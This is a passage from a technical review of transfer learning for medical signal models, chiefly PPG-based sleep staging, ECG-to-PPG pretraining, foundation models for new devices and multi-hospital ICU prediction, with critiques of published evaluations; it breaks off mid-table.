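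*Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) reports the same harm from adapting an ultrasound model on very few scans. Even adapting on the largest set did not improve on the unadapted model, which had little error left to remove. A clinic should therefore test the unadapted model before labelling data for adaptation.

### What the adapted score means

The abstract of the SleepPPG-Net paper presents the adapted network's score of 0.74 as good generalisation to an external database. That is misleading, because the adapted network has trained on three-quarters of CFS. Like the 0.75 on held-out MESA patients, its score measures performance on new patients from a cohort used in training. The estimate for a clinic that labels none of its own data is still 0.67.

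The experiment also doesn't show how much the MESA weights contributed, because it doesn't include the same network trained from scratch on the 240 CFS patients. If that network had also scored 0.74, the MESA weights would only have saved some computing time.

*Towards More Accurate Automatic Sleep Staging* shows that a large gain from adaptation can owe little to the source cohort. One of its target cohorts wore electrodes behind the ear, a position new to the network. Using that signal and an eye channel, the network classified 19.4% of windows correctly before adaptation and 82.3% after. A network trained from scratch on the new cohort reached 81.5%, so the source weights accounted for less than one point of the 63-point rise.

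The RobustSleepNet experiments include this comparison for all eight cohorts. The scores are average F1 over five sleep stages, in per cent.

| Target cohort | Nights | Unadapted | Trained on target only | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOD-H, healthy adults | 25 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 85.1 |
| DOD-O, sleep apnoea | 55 | 79.2 | 80.5 | 82.7 |
| CAP | 106 | 64.9 | 71.8 | 73.8 |
| MASS, Montreal archive | 115 | 78.7 | 81.1 | 82.5 |
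| Sleep-EDF, in-bed hours | 197 | 74.4 | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| MrOS, older men | 586 | 72.6 | 74.1 | 75.6 |
| MESA | 2,053 | 74.9 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| SHHS, visit 2 | 2,651 | 76.3 | 79.2 | 80.0 |

Adaptation raised the score by an average of 4.0 points over the unadapted network. Training on the target cohort alone would have raised it by 2.4 points, so the source weights contributed the other 1.6. They contributed most in the smallest cohort (3.5 points) and almost nothing in MESA (0.3 points). In DOD-H, the unadapted network scored higher than the one trained only on the target cohort, which had only about 20 nights of training data.

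CFS has 240 adaptation patients, in the middle of this range, where the source weights added one or two points. But the pulse carries much less information about sleep stage than brain waves, so a pulse network may need more data before it can perform as well without the source weights. The adult-to-child study below suggests that it does.

### Relatives in the training and test groups

Kotzen and colleagues apparently did not keep families together when they divided CFS. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, researchers chose the 735 people for the last CFS examination from families in which siblings had extreme values of apnoea severity.

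If a test patient has one relative among the 320 patients, a random split has a 75% chance of putting that relative in the adaptation group, because the group contains 240 of the other 319 patients. With two relatives, the chance that at least one is in the group is 94%. So unless the 320 recordings include very few relatives, many test patients had a parent, sibling or child in the adaptation group.

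This inflates the score only if relatives resemble each other more than other CFS patients do, in ways the network can use. Leocadio‐Miguel, Taporoski and colleagues (2024), in *Heritability of sleep architecture based on home polysomnography*, studied 648 members of a Brazilian family cohort and estimated that genes account for 18% of the variation in total sleep time. Siblings share half of those genetic effects on average, which would give their sleep times a correlation of only about 0.09. Pulse shape could run more strongly in families. But siblings picked for opposite extremes of apnoea differ in apnoea severity, which affects the score.

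The inflation is probably small, but nobody seems to have measured it. CFS has pedigree records, so a team could repeat the experiment with each family kept in a single fold and check whether the result is still 0.74.

### From adults to children

Few public datasets of children's sleep exist, so children are an obvious case for transfer learning. *Automated sleep staging on reduced channels in children with epilepsy* describes an EEG network trained on 200 healthy adults and then on children. The scoring rules are the same at both ages, so its developers expected the adult network to do fairly well on children from the start.

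*Deep Learning for Pediatric Sleep Staging From Photoplethysmography*, which uses the pulse signal, includes the two comparisons that the CFS experiment lacks. The team fine-tuned a network trained on adults, using 80% of the recordings from CHAT, a trial of surgery for sleep apnoea in children, and compared it with the same network trained on CHAT from scratch. They tested both on held-out children from CHAT and on 825 recordings from a Tel Aviv hospital. The table gives kappa for three classes: wake, REM sleep and non-REM sleep.

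| Test set | Started from adult weights | Trained from scratch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAT, held-out children | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Tel Aviv, over five | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Tel Aviv, under five | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.11 |

The adult weights helped on every test set, but the size of the benefit within CHAT is harder to believe. Attia and colleagues' network for adults reached a three-class kappa of 0.83 on MESA. The benchmark's 0.65 is therefore poor for a network of this type, and the developers may not have trained it as well as they could have.

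The adapted network scored 0.16 lower on the older Tel Aviv children than on CHAT, while the network trained from scratch scored 0.01 lower. About two-thirds of the adapted network's advantage within CHAT disappeared at the other hospital. The further training may have taught the network details specific to CHAT, such as its sensors and scorers. *RobustSleepNet* raises the same concern about its own adapted networks. Alternatively, the Tel Aviv recordings may be harder to classify, and the network trained from scratch may have performed too poorly for that to show.

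A high score after transfer learning does not show how well a model will work at the next hospital. Kotzen and colleagues did not test the CFS-adapted network on a third cohort or retest it on MESA. Given the children's results, its score of 0.74 should not be expected to hold at another clinic.

### Separate models by sex, age and apnoea severity

Transfer learning can also adapt a model to one type of patient within a cohort. Hossain and Kshirsagar (2026), in *Demographic-Aware Transfer Learning for Sleep Stage Classification in Clinical Polysomnography*, trained a network on brain, eye, muscle and heart signals from 100 patients at a Duke University sleep laboratory. They then trained separate copies further on men, women, three age groups, four levels of apnoea severity, and pairs of these traits. The general network had a five-stage kappa of 0.589. The copy for men had 0.680, the copy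 for women had 0.629, and the copies for apnoea severity ranged from 0.607 for severe apnoea to 0.686 for none.

The abstract reports that 35 of 37 specialised models were better than the general one, but the tables list 35 models, and four of them score below it. Three of those four are for patients with severe apnoea.

The comparison is unfair because the general network's score of 0.589 covers all patients. People without apnoea are easier to stage, so the general network might also have scored well above 0.589 on them. Hossain and Kshirsagar do not report its score for each group.

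However, easier groups can't explain the whole gain. The copies for men and women together cover the full cohort, and their average accuracy, weighted by number of patients, is 75.2%, against 70.5% for the general network. The same calculation gives 74.5% for the age groups and 75.0% for apnoea severity. These three different ways of dividing the patients produced almost the same gain, which suggests that the second round of training helped and the choice of groups hardly mattered. The study has no control with further training on randomly chosen patients, which would have tested this.

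The models for pairs of traits deserve even less trust. Their groups contain 5 to 21 patients, and the test procedure is hard to follow. Each round of testing is supposed to start from a network that was not trained on that round's test patients. There are five such networks, each trained without a different set of 20 patients, but the pairs have only three rounds, so the tested members of a group would all have to come from three of the five sets. That is unlikely to happen by chance for a group of 13, so either some patients were not tested or some had already been used in training.

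Fiorillo and colleagues' larger experiment in Bern is the better guide. In it, separate models for different ages did no better than one model for everybody. Neither study tested its specialised models on a different cohort.

### Recalibration as a cheaper alternative

Recalibration leaves the network alone and corrects only its output. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) uses the standard form, fitted separately for each diagnosis:

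logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, a is the intercept and b is the slope. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 75% and one of 10% becomes 25%.

Recalibrating a model means fitting only two numbers, which takes far fewer labels than training a whole network. *MedJev* (2026) tests a model that predicts clinical outcomes without training on local patients. For deaths in hospital, its predicted risks were off by an average of 0.286. Recalibration on 50 labelled patients cut this to about 0.03 and left the AUROC unchanged. Models trained from scratch on up to 1,000 local patients had a lower AUROC. For some other outcomes, the locally trained models ranked patients better, so recalibration alone would not have been enough.

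Correcting for prevalence alone may need no new labels. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) describes a web tool for predicting antibiotic resistance that makes this correction using the resistance rate a hospital enters. Methods that do need labels can fail when the outcome is rare. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) counts recalibration as failed when the local sample has only one kind of outcome. If 3% of patients have the event, this happens in about 5% of samples of 100 patients.

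For sleep staging, a similar correction could improve kappa as well as calibration, because multiplying each stage's probability by a constant for that stage would sometimes change the most probable stage. If a window has a 55% probability of light sleep and 35% of deep sleep, doubling the weight of deep sleep makes it the prediction. Kotzen and colleagues report that SleepPPG-Net consistently underestimates deep sleep, so a correction may easily improve its results. The constants would have to come from labelled CFS nights rather than the ratio of deep sleep in the two cohorts, because the team had already weighted the stages in training to offset their unequal frequency.

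Recalibration with four stages has only three free constants, and a handful of nights might be enough to fit them. It could achieve part of the 0.07 gain from transfer learning with a fraction of the labels, but nobody appears to have tried it on CFS.

### What the labels cost

Every labelled night for a pulse classifier needs a full polysomnography, with one technician watching overnight and another scoring the recording. Kotzen and colleagues cite average waits of 80 days for the examination in Australia and Singapore. A laboratory with one bed, running five nights a week, would need about 24 weeks to record 120 patients for adaptation, and technicians would have to score up to 144,000 windows.

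A clinic that already stores pulse signals with its scored polysomnographies can skip most of this work, but a company with a new wristband needs people to wear it during scored nights. The Tel Aviv clinic collected such recordings from 50 patients for Attia and colleagues, and 38 of them appear in the final data. Of the five outside cohorts in that study, only CFS has more than 120 patients.

A clinic must also keep some patients out of training to test the adapted model. With 30 test patients and the spread of scores in CFS, the median kappa has a standard error of about 0.02. That is as large as the difference in median kappa between adapting on 50 patients and on 120, so a small clinic could not tell from its own data whether the extra labelling had improved the model.

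The choice of technician matters too. In DOD-O, five experts scored the same 55 nights, and the RobustSleepNet researchers trained a separate network on each expert's labels. On the seven other cohorts, the average F1 of these networks ranged from 57.7% to 65.3%, while a network trained on the experts' consensus reached 66.2%. If a clinic adapts a model to one technician's labels and tests it on labels from the same person, the measured improvement will include what the model learned of that technician's habits. A second technician could score the test nights independently, which would cost little compared with recording them.

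## Pretraining on a different sensor

Few older sleep studies include the pulse wave (PPG), but nearly all include an ECG. *wav2sleep* (Carter and Tarassenko, 2024) uses recordings from seven cohorts. Of these recordings, 15,368 have an ECG and only 3,686 have a PPG. Cross-sensor pretraining uses the extra ECG data by training a network on ECG nights first and then continuing on PPG nights. The ECG nights usually come from another cohort, so the patients, the technicians and often the scoring manual change along with the sensor.

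### What the two signals share

The ECG and the PPG both show when the heart beats, and breathing affects both. Carter and Tarassenko describe sleep staging as two steps that a network learns together. The first estimates physiological quantities such as heart rate and breathing rate from the signal, and the second predicts a sleep stage from those quantities. The link between heart rate and deep sleep does not depend on the sensor, so a network can learn the second step from overnight ECG recordings. It then needs the PPG recordings mainly to learn how to read the pulse.

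The signals differ in shape, since each heartbeat produces a sharp electrical spike in the ECG and a smooth wave of blood volume in the PPG. The timing also differs slightly. The pulse takes a moment to travel from the heart to the wrist, and this delay changes through the night with blood pressure and the tension of the arteries:

interval between pulses = interval between heartbeats + change in delay

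If the pulse arrives 250 milliseconds after one heartbeat and 260 milliseconds after the next, the PPG interval is 10 milliseconds too long. Arm movement causes larger errors and sometimes makes it impossible to find the beats.

Radha and colleagues measured the effect of these differences by calculating 127 heart-rate variability features from ECG and wrist PPG recorded on the same nights. The ECG and PPG versions of a feature had an average correlation of 0.76. Simple statistics, such as the median interval between beats, agreed almost perfectly (above 0.99). Features that describe the fine structure of the beat sequence agreed much less, and one had a correlation of only 0.07. A network that relies on such features has to relearn them for the PPG.

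### Adapting 3% of the weights

Radha and colleagues pretrained their network on Siesta, which has 584 nights from 292 people in seven European countries. The recordings date from 1997 to 2000 and were scored by the Rechtschaffen and Kales rules. The PPG data came from 60 healthy people in Eindhoven, who each slept one or two nights in a hotel in 2014 and 2015, wearing a wrist sensor. A technician scored these nights by the AASM rules.

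The network has three parts and about 260,000 weights. An input layer condenses the 127 features of each 30-second window into 32 numbers. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information forwards and backwards through the night, turns these into 128 numbers that reflect the surrounding windows. Output layers convert those into probabilities for the four stages.

The LSTM contains 96.6% of the weights. Radha and colleagues expected what it had learned about how sleep unfolds over a night to apply to any sensor, so they froze it, leaving its weights unchanged during further training. They adapted the input layer, the output layers or both, which together have roughly 9,000 weights. In each of four rounds, they trained on 45 Eindhoven participants and tested on the other 15.

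| Training | Eindhoven test signal | Mean kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Siesta ECG only | ECG | 0.62 |
| Siesta ECG only | PPG | 0.57 |
| Eindhoven PPG only | PPG | 0.55 |
| Siesta ECG, then input layer adapted to PPG | PPG | 0.62 |
| Siesta ECG, then output layers adapted to PPG | PPG | 0.63 |
| Siesta ECG, then both adapted to PPG | PPG | 0.65 |

The first two rows isolate the effect of the sensor, because the network, the people and the nights are the same. Changing from ECG to wrist PPG lowered the score by 0.05. Van Gilst, Wulterkens and colleagues (2020), in *Direct application of an ECG-based sleep staging algorithm on reflective photoplethysmography data*, also found that performance was lower when they ran an unchanged ECG-based stager on wrist PPG.

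Adaptation improved performance by more than the change of sensor had reduced it, so it must have adjusted the network to something else as well, probably the difference in deep sleep between the cohorts. Deep sleep made up 14% of sleep in Siesta and 26% in Eindhoven, where the people were healthier and the scoring manual was newer. Adapting both ends of the network raised the F1 score for deep sleep from 0.66 to 0.74, but raised the scores for wake and REM sleep by only 0.02 each.

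An earlier version of the experiment supports this reading. *LSTM knowledge transfer for HRV-based sleep staging* (2018) reports that adapting to the Eindhoven participants' ECG helped about as much as adapting to their PPG. The ECG gain involved no change of sensor, so it has to come from the new people or the new scoring rules. Adaptation to a new cohort, as in the CFS experiment, could account for much of the rise from 0.57 to 0.65.

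The ECG nights themselves were still valuable. With only 45 people to learn from, the network scored 0.55 without them and 0.65 with them.

### Tests on MESA

MESA has about forty times as many PPG patients as each Eindhoven training group, and the results of pretraining there are mixed. Kotzen and colleagues pretrained their three models on ECG recordings from SHHS and compared them with the same models trained from scratch on MESA. Pretraining raised the pulse-rate model's median kappa from 0.64 to 0.69. The feature model stayed at 0.66, and SleepPPG-Net went from 0.74 to 0.75, a difference they do not consider important.

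The pulse-rate model probably gained the most because heart rate is nearly the same series whichever sensor measures it. The feature model also uses the pulse's shape, which has no counterpart in an ECG, so pretraining on ECG could teach it only about the heart-rate features.

Pretraining also shortened SleepPPG-Net's training on MESA from 30 passes through the data to 5. But pretraining on SHHS, which has almost three times as many nights, itself takes time, so total computing time falls only if several projects reuse the pretrained weights.

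Li and colleagues report a much larger gain for their network, DCA-Sleep, which they pretrained on more than 10,000 ECG recordings from six datasets. Its kappa was 0.534 when they trained it only on MESA's PPG and 0.652 with ECG pretraining.

DCA-Sleep has an encoder that compresses the signal, a decoder that expands it, attention modules that connect the two, and a final classifier. Li and colleagues tried three ways of adapting the pretrained network to PPG. In each, they trained part of the network and froze the rest. The table gives mean kappa from cross-validation within each cohort.

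| Parts adapted to PPG | MESA | CAP | CFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.622 | 0.686 | 0.681 |
| Decoder and classifier | 0.652 | 0.716 | 0.718 |
| Decoder, classifier and attention | 0.647 | 0.701 | 0.694 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the middle option is the best compromise, because adapting more weights risks overfitting a small dataset. On MESA, the difference between the two best options is far smaller than the variation between test groups. The encoder kept its ECG-trained weights on all three cohorts. This is an odd choice, since the encoder takes the raw wave as input, where the two signals differ most, and Radha and colleagues had gained 0.05 by adapting only their input layer. Li and colleagues did not test adapting the encoder, which might have outperformed the options they reported.

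Their kappas for CFS and CAP also look too high. For CFS, they report that the network recognised 88% of wake, 50% of light sleep, 50% of deep sleep and 88% of REM sleep. With the stage proportions Kotzen and colleagues found in CFS, this gives an accuracy of about 68% and a kappa of about 0.53, not the reported 0.718. Even if all four stages were equally common, kappa would be only 0.59. The same calculation for MESA gives about 0.58 instead of 0.652, so the gain there may be overstated too.

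Carter and Tarassenko ran the most controlled comparison. They trained their own wav2sleep network and a rebuilt SleepPPG-Net on the same patients with the same procedure, and averaged each result over three training runs. They tried training on PPG alone, pretraining on ECG before training on PPG, and training on several signals at once.

wav2sleep takes the joint approach, with separate encoders for the ECG, the PPG and each of two breathing belts. Another module merges the signals available in each window. Training hides signals at random (the PPG 10% of the time, the ECG 50% and each belt 70%), so the network learns to work with any subset and can use the PPG alone at test time. The table gives kappa pooled over all epochs, for test patients with PPG only. CCSHS is a study of children and adolescents from Cleveland, and CHAT is the trial of surgery for children's sleep apnoea.

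| Network and training | MESA | CHAT | CFS | CCSHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleepPPG-Net, PPG only | 0.713 | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.803 |
| SleepPPG-Net, ECG then PPG | 0.724 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.808 |
| wav2sleep, PPG only | 0.728 | 0.777 | 0.751 | 0.817 |
| wav2sleep, ECG then PPG | 0.732 | 0.779 | 0.754 | 0.811 |
| wav2sleep, all signals jointly | 0.742 | 0.793 | 0.763 | 0.832 |

ECG pretraining raised SleepPPG-Net's score by 0.005 to 0.015. It raised wav2sleep's score by at most 0.004 and lowered it on CCSHS. Joint training scored 0.012 to 0.016 higher than training on PPG alone in every cohort. Carter and Tarassenko attribute joint training's advantage to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from the first dataset while training on the second.

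A simpler possible explanation is that the jointly trained network also learned from breathing belts, while the pretrained one was trained only on ECG and PPG. A joint version without the belts would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include one. The gain also depends on how often training hides each signal. When Carter and Tarassenko hid the PPG 20% of the time instead of 10%, kappa with PPG alone fell by 0.01 to 0.02, enough to cancel most of the gain, while kappa with ECG alone rose by about as much.

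Another approach does not need overnight ECG recordings with sleep labels. In *On Improving PPG-Based Sleep Staging*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) generated an artificial ECG from each PPG recording, gave a network both signals and reported a substantial gain on MESA. The artificial ECG contains no information about the patient beyond what is in the PPG, but it can present that information in a form that is easier to learn from, or add general knowledge that the generating model learned from other data.

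### Why the gains differ

The next table puts the ECG-to-PPG results side by side.

| Network | PPG training data | PPG only | With ECG pretraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, DCA-Sleep | about 1,640 MESA patients | 0.534 | 0.652 | 0.118 |
| Radha and colleagues, LSTM | 45 Eindhoven participants | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Kotzen and colleagues, pulse-rate model | 1,850 MESA patients | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
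| Kotzen and colleagues, feature model | 1,850 MESA patients | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Carter and Tarassenko, rebuilt SleepPPG-Net | 1,541 MESA nights and other cohorts | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.011 |
| Carter and Tarassenko, wav2sleep | 1,541 MESA nights and other cohorts | 0.728 | 0.732 | 0.004 |
| Kotzen and colleagues, SleepPPG-Net | 1,850 MESA patients | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

Pretraining helps most where the score without it is lowest. DCA-Sleep improved the most, but even with 10,000 extra ECG recordings it scored 0.09 lower than SleepPPG-Net trained on MESA alone.

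The scores are not strictly comparable between papers. All use four classes, but Li and colleagues average kappa over ten test groups that cover all of MESA, Kotzen and colleagues take the median over 204 patients, and Carter and Tarassenko pool all epochs from 200 nights, after excluding recordings without full sleep-stage labels. The two versions of SleepPPG-Net with ECG pretraining, which scored 0.75 and 0.724, suggest how much such choices matter. A gap of 0.09 is probably too large to come from the scoring method alone.

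DCA-Sleep's low starting point therefore seems to come from the network or its training rather than a shortage of PPG nights, since it had almost as many MESA patients as SleepPPG-Net. It reads only 20 minutes of signal at a time, too little to cover a sleep cycle, while SleepPPG-Net can use more than three hours. The sensor does not seem to be the problem either, because DCA-Sleep reached only 0.586 when Li and colleagues trained and tested it on MESA's ECG. Adapting only the classifier of the ECG-pretrained network already gave 0.622, so most of the gain of 0.118 came from starting with a better-trained network.

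The Eindhoven result has a different cause, a shortage of training data. When a network with 260,000 weights has only 45 people to learn from, 292 extra people can make a large difference even with another sensor. On present evidence, ECG pretraining is worthwhile for a new device with a few dozen labelled nights, but adds only about 0.01 for a good network with well over a thousand. Nobody seems to have trained the same network with and without ECG pretraining on 50, 200 and 1,000 PPG nights, which would show how many nights it takes for the benefit to disappear.

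A developer who already has many nights of PPG recordings may gain more from other changes. Zheng and colleagues raised accuracy on MESA by 3.7 to 5.7 percentage points in four different networks by training on finer labels, whereas ECG pretraining added one point to SleepPPG-Net.

### The missing test on an unseen cohort

All the gains in that table were measured on new patients from a cohort that also supplied PPG training data. They show whether ECG pretraining helps a clinic that has labelled its own recordings. Testing whether it helps a clinic that installs a finished model would require training two models on the same PPG data, one with ECG pretraining and one without, and comparing them on a cohort that is in neither model's training data.

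Kotzen and colleagues trained SleepPPG-Net on MESA with and without ECG pretraining, but they ran only the pretrained versions on CFS. The unadapted kappa of 0.67 therefore can't be compared with a result from the network that had no ECG pretraining. That comparison would need no new recordings, only a run of the second network on the same 320 patients.

Pretraining on ECG nights from SHHS gained 0.01 on MESA, but it might help more on CFS. Technicians scored both SHHS and CFS by the older manual, and both contain more deep sleep than MESA. SHHS also includes people in their forties and early fifties, who are missing from MESA. However, the five further passes through MESA could have erased most of what the network learned from SHHS, in which case the gain on CFS would be small too.

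*A Scoping Review of Deep Learning Methods for Photoplethysmography Data* credits ECG pretraining with better accuracy and better generalisation across datasets. The experiments above support the claim about accuracy, mostly for small cohorts and weak networks. None of them tests generalisation, because none compares pretrained and unpretrained PPG models on an outside cohort.

Several of these studies held out whole cohorts, but for other purposes. Radha and colleagues' ECG network scored 0.57 on PPG from the Eindhoven participants without training on any of their data. Training on 45 of those participants gave about the same score (0.55), which is encouraging for a clinic with no labels, but the experiment did not include a PPG network trained on another cohort for comparison.

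Li and colleagues excluded two datasets, ISRUC and DOD, from all training. DCA-Sleep's average F1 on them was 0.71 and 0.72, compared with 0.71 to 0.76 on the datasets it was trained on. But these were ECG recordings, so the small drop doesn't show how well the model would handle a different sensor.

Carter and Tarassenko also tested the opposite direction, whether PPG in the training data helps a network to read an unseen cohort's ECG. They held out MROS, a study of older men that has ECG but no PPG. Kappa on MROS was 0.746 after training on ECG alone, 0.748 with the breathing belts added and 0.750 with PPG as well. The choice of network mattered far more, as SleepPPG-Net trained on ECG scored 0.712. However, ECG nights were plentiful in training, and there was little for the PPG to add.

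### Large pretrained models

Researchers have also pretrained much larger models, often called foundation models, on millions of recordings, mostly without labels, and then used them for many tasks. Three studies from 2026 involve a change of sensor or device. *Biosignal Fingerprinting* (Liu, Liu and colleagues) trains a model called M2AE on paired ECG and PPG. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer* (Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues) runs hospital ECG models on recordings from portable devices. *Contactless Sleep Staging with Radar* (Krauss, Richer and colleagues) moves a smaller model from worn sensors to a radar under the mattress.

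The table shows what was new about each test. A cohort is unseen only if none of its data was used in pretraining or in the labelled training that followed.

| Study | Test data | Cohort in pretraining? | Labels from the cohort in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | SIMBAND, PPG | no | yes |
| Liu and colleagues | CODE-15, ECG | no | yes |
| Liu and colleagues | MIMIC-III, ECG and PPG | yes, other patients | yes |
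| Coppola and colleagues | CinC 2017, handheld ECG | no | no |
| Coppola and colleagues | Icentia11k, patch ECG | no | no |
| Coppola and colleagues | 13 hospital ECG datasets | 10 of the 13 | yes |
| Krauss and colleagues | EmpkinS, radar | no | yes |

#### ECG and PPG in one model

Liu and colleagues pretrained M2AE on 3.4 million pairs of ten-second ECG and PPG segments from MIMIC-III, an intensive-care database, and VitalDB, a database of patients in surgery. Each segment is divided into 32 patches. At each patch position, the model receives either the ECG or the PPG and has to reconstruct the other. A second training objective makes the model's summaries of segments from the same person similar and those from different people dissimilar. After pretraining, they froze the model and trained a small classifier on its summaries for each task.

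The PPG cohort new to the model was SIMBAND, which has 876 recordings of normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation or extra beats. M2AE reached an AUROC of 0.956, nearly 4% above the next-best model. This is the closest thing to evidence that ECG in pretraining helps on another cohort's PPG, since PaPaGei, one of the models it outperformed, was pretrained on PPG alone. But the models also differ in design and training data, and the classifiers were trained on SIMBAND's labels. Comparing M2AE with a PPG-only version of itself on the same recordings would be fairer.

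On CODE-15, a Brazilian ECG collection, M2AE scored 0.974 on a five-way rhythm task, slightly below the 0.978 of ECG-FM, which was trained only on ECG. M2AE did slightly better at predicting death (0.729 against 0.713).

Its clearest advantage over the single-sensor models was in detecting high blood pressure in MIMIC-III patients, where it reached 0.877, against 0.793 for the combined summaries of ECG-FM and PaPaGei. Liu and colleagues kept these test patients out of the pretraining, but the patients came from the same hospital and the same monitors as the pretraining patients. Liu and colleagues conclude that the summaries transfer across devices, but this needs a test like the one on SIMBAND, with classifiers trained elsewhere.

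Liu and colleagues also tried pretraining separate ECG and PPG models and merging them afterwards. Training on both signals from the start worked better, in line with Carter and Tarassenko's result for sleep.

#### Hospital ECG to portable devices

A hospital ECG records the heart from 12 angles, called leads, while a handheld recorder or adhesive patch usually records one. Coppola and colleagues took seven published models trained on 12-lead ECGs, plus their own model, RELAY, which they pretrained on 9.2 million ECGs from five countries. They trained each model further on labelled hospital ECGs from PTB-XL, a German dataset, then ran it unchanged on two device datasets. CinC 2017 contains 8,528 handheld recordings, and the Icentia11k sample contains 58,657 ten-second windows from a chest patch. No model trained on either dataset at any stage of the study, so both test generalisation to unseen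 cohorts.

| Model | AUROC, handheld | AUROC, patch |
|---|---|---|
| Seven published models, range | 0.413–0.808 | 0.481–0.704 |
| RELAY | 0.876 | 0.815 |

On hospital data, the published models had average AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90 with all 12 leads, and RELAY scored 0.88. Hospital scores were therefore a poor guide to performance on a device.

Part of the problem is how the models handle missing leads. Six of the seven require 12 leads as input, so Coppola and colleagues filled the 11 missing ones with zeros, which resemble the signal from a detached electrode. The seventh, ST-MEM, accepts fewer leads but requires each one to be identified. The patch matches none of the standard leads, and ST-MEM's AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.82 depending on which lead they specified.

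RELAY instead represents an ECG as a network of short segments from the available leads. During pretraining, it receives a new random selection of one to 12 leads each time. Coppola and colleagues tested these choices one at a time by retraining versions of RELAY. Filling missing leads with zeros throughout, instead of leaving them out, lowered AUROC by 0.056 to 0.064. Giving the model all 12 leads throughout pretraining lowered it by 0.018 to 0.039. They ran these experiments on Brazilian hospital ECGs with leads removed, so the results show the effect of missing leads but not of noise, dry electrodes or patient movement.

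RELAY's lead on the real devices is harder to explain, because RELAY also differs from the other models in size, training data and pretraining method. ECG-JEPA, one of the published models, was slightly better than RELAY at detecting atrial fibrillation on the handheld recorder (0.876 against 0.861), and every model was close to chance at detecting early beats from the upper chambers of the heart in the patch data.

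The decision thresholds transferred worse than the rankings, as they had for Mishra and colleagues' network. Coppola and colleagues chose a threshold for each model that gave 90% specificity for atrial fibrillation on hospital ECGs, and applied it to the device recordings. Four of the published models then flagged almost every recording, and on the handheld recorder the other three found at most 11% of the cases. RELAY did better, with 98.7% sensitivity but 41.4% specificity on the handheld recorder.

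If 20 of 1,000 people have atrial fibrillation, RELAY at that threshold would find nearly all 20 but raise about 574 false alarms, instead of the 98 expected at 90% specificity. Choosing the threshold on hospital ECGs reduced to a single lead changed the models' ranking, and ECG-JEPA did better than RELAY on the handheld recorder. Even the best pretrained model needs some labelled recordings from the new device before anyone can rely on its alarms.

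The 13 hospital datasets are a weaker test of how the models would do at a new hospital. Each model had trained on labelled patients from the dataset it was tested on, and ten of the datasets also contributed unlabelled ECGs to RELAY's pretraining. RELAY had the highest score on 26 of 29 tasks with one randomly chosen lead, but these results only show how well the models cope with missing leads.

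#### Worn sensors to radar

Krauss and colleagues placed four radar units under a mattress and used software to estimate heartbeats, breathing and movement from the radar signals. They had usable nights from 36 people, 28 for training and 8 for testing. They pretrained an LSTM on similar features from 896 MESA participants, who had worn an ECG, breathing belts and a wrist movement sensor. They then trained it further on the radar nights.

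They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with features from the ordinary sensors the same people wore on the same nights. The table gives median scores for five sleep stages.

| Signal in the small cohort | Trained on that cohort only | Pretrained on MESA | Gain |
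|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Worn sensors | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

Pretraining helped almost equally whether or not the sensor changed. The benefit probably came from seeing 896 more sleepers, as it did in Eindhoven, and the remaining gap of 0.13 is a rough estimate of what is lost by using radar. With three stages instead of five, however, the gain was 0.11 for radar and 0.29 for the worn sensors, so the similar gains with five stages may be partly luck. With only eight test participants, one or two unusual sleepers can shift a median considerably.

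The radar cohort was new to the pretrained network, but the final model was trained on 28 of its participants. The eight test participants came from the same study, which enrolled only healthy people, and slept above the same radar units. Krauss and colleagues say that testing on other radar cohorts would require radar and polysomnography recordings from several sites. Until such data exist, the score of 0.47 applies only to new sleepers in that laboratory.

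## Training on several cohorts at once

A hospital that cannot label its own recordings depends on a model trained on data from elsewhere. Developers can make that model more likely to work at the hospital by training it on several cohorts, because a relation that several cohorts share is more likely to hold in a new one.

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, give the example of a hospital whose sepsis protocol prescribes certain tests whenever staff suspect an infection. A model trained there can score well by relying on the tests rather than on signs of illness, and will do worse in a hospital with a different protocol. If the developers add data from two hospitals with other protocols, the tests predict sepsis less reliably across the pool, while low blood pressure still predicts it, so the model relies more on blood pressure.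 Pike's observation patterns, which helped in Boston but not elsewhere, are another example of a local relation.

Pooling cohorts weakens the relations specific to each hospital but does not remove them. A flexible network may identify a patient's hospital from the measurements and use the relations specific to it, which do not help at a new hospital. Researchers therefore still need to test on an unseen cohort, usually with the leave-one-cohort-out test. With four cohorts, this test produces four models, each trained on three cohorts and tested on the fourth. Developers normally then release a fifth model trained on all four, so the scores describe the training method and not the released model.

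### Four intensive-care sources

Rockenschaub and colleagues combined four databases with 334,812 intensive-care stays between 2003 and 2019, and kept 311,400 after removing children and patients with too little data. AUMCdb (20,636 stays) comes from one hospital in Amsterdam, HiRID (32,338) from one in Switzerland and MIMIC (75,652) from one in Boston, while eICU (182,774) covers 208 US hospitals. The team converted all four to the same 52 variables, mostly vital signs and blood tests, with one value an hour. They filled gaps with the last known value and flagged the filled values, so a model could still use information about how often staff took measurements.

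The models estimated the risk of death in intensive care once, after 24 hours. Every hour, they estimated the separate risks that acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) and sepsis would begin within six hours.

For each outcome, the team trained models on each source alone, on the three sources other than the test source, and on all four. They tested every model on held-out patients. The tables give the AUROC of a recurrent network, which reads the record hour by hour. When a model was trained and tested on the same source, its score is a target-trained reference.

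**Death in intensive care**

| Trained on | AUMCdb | HiRID | eICU | MIMIC |
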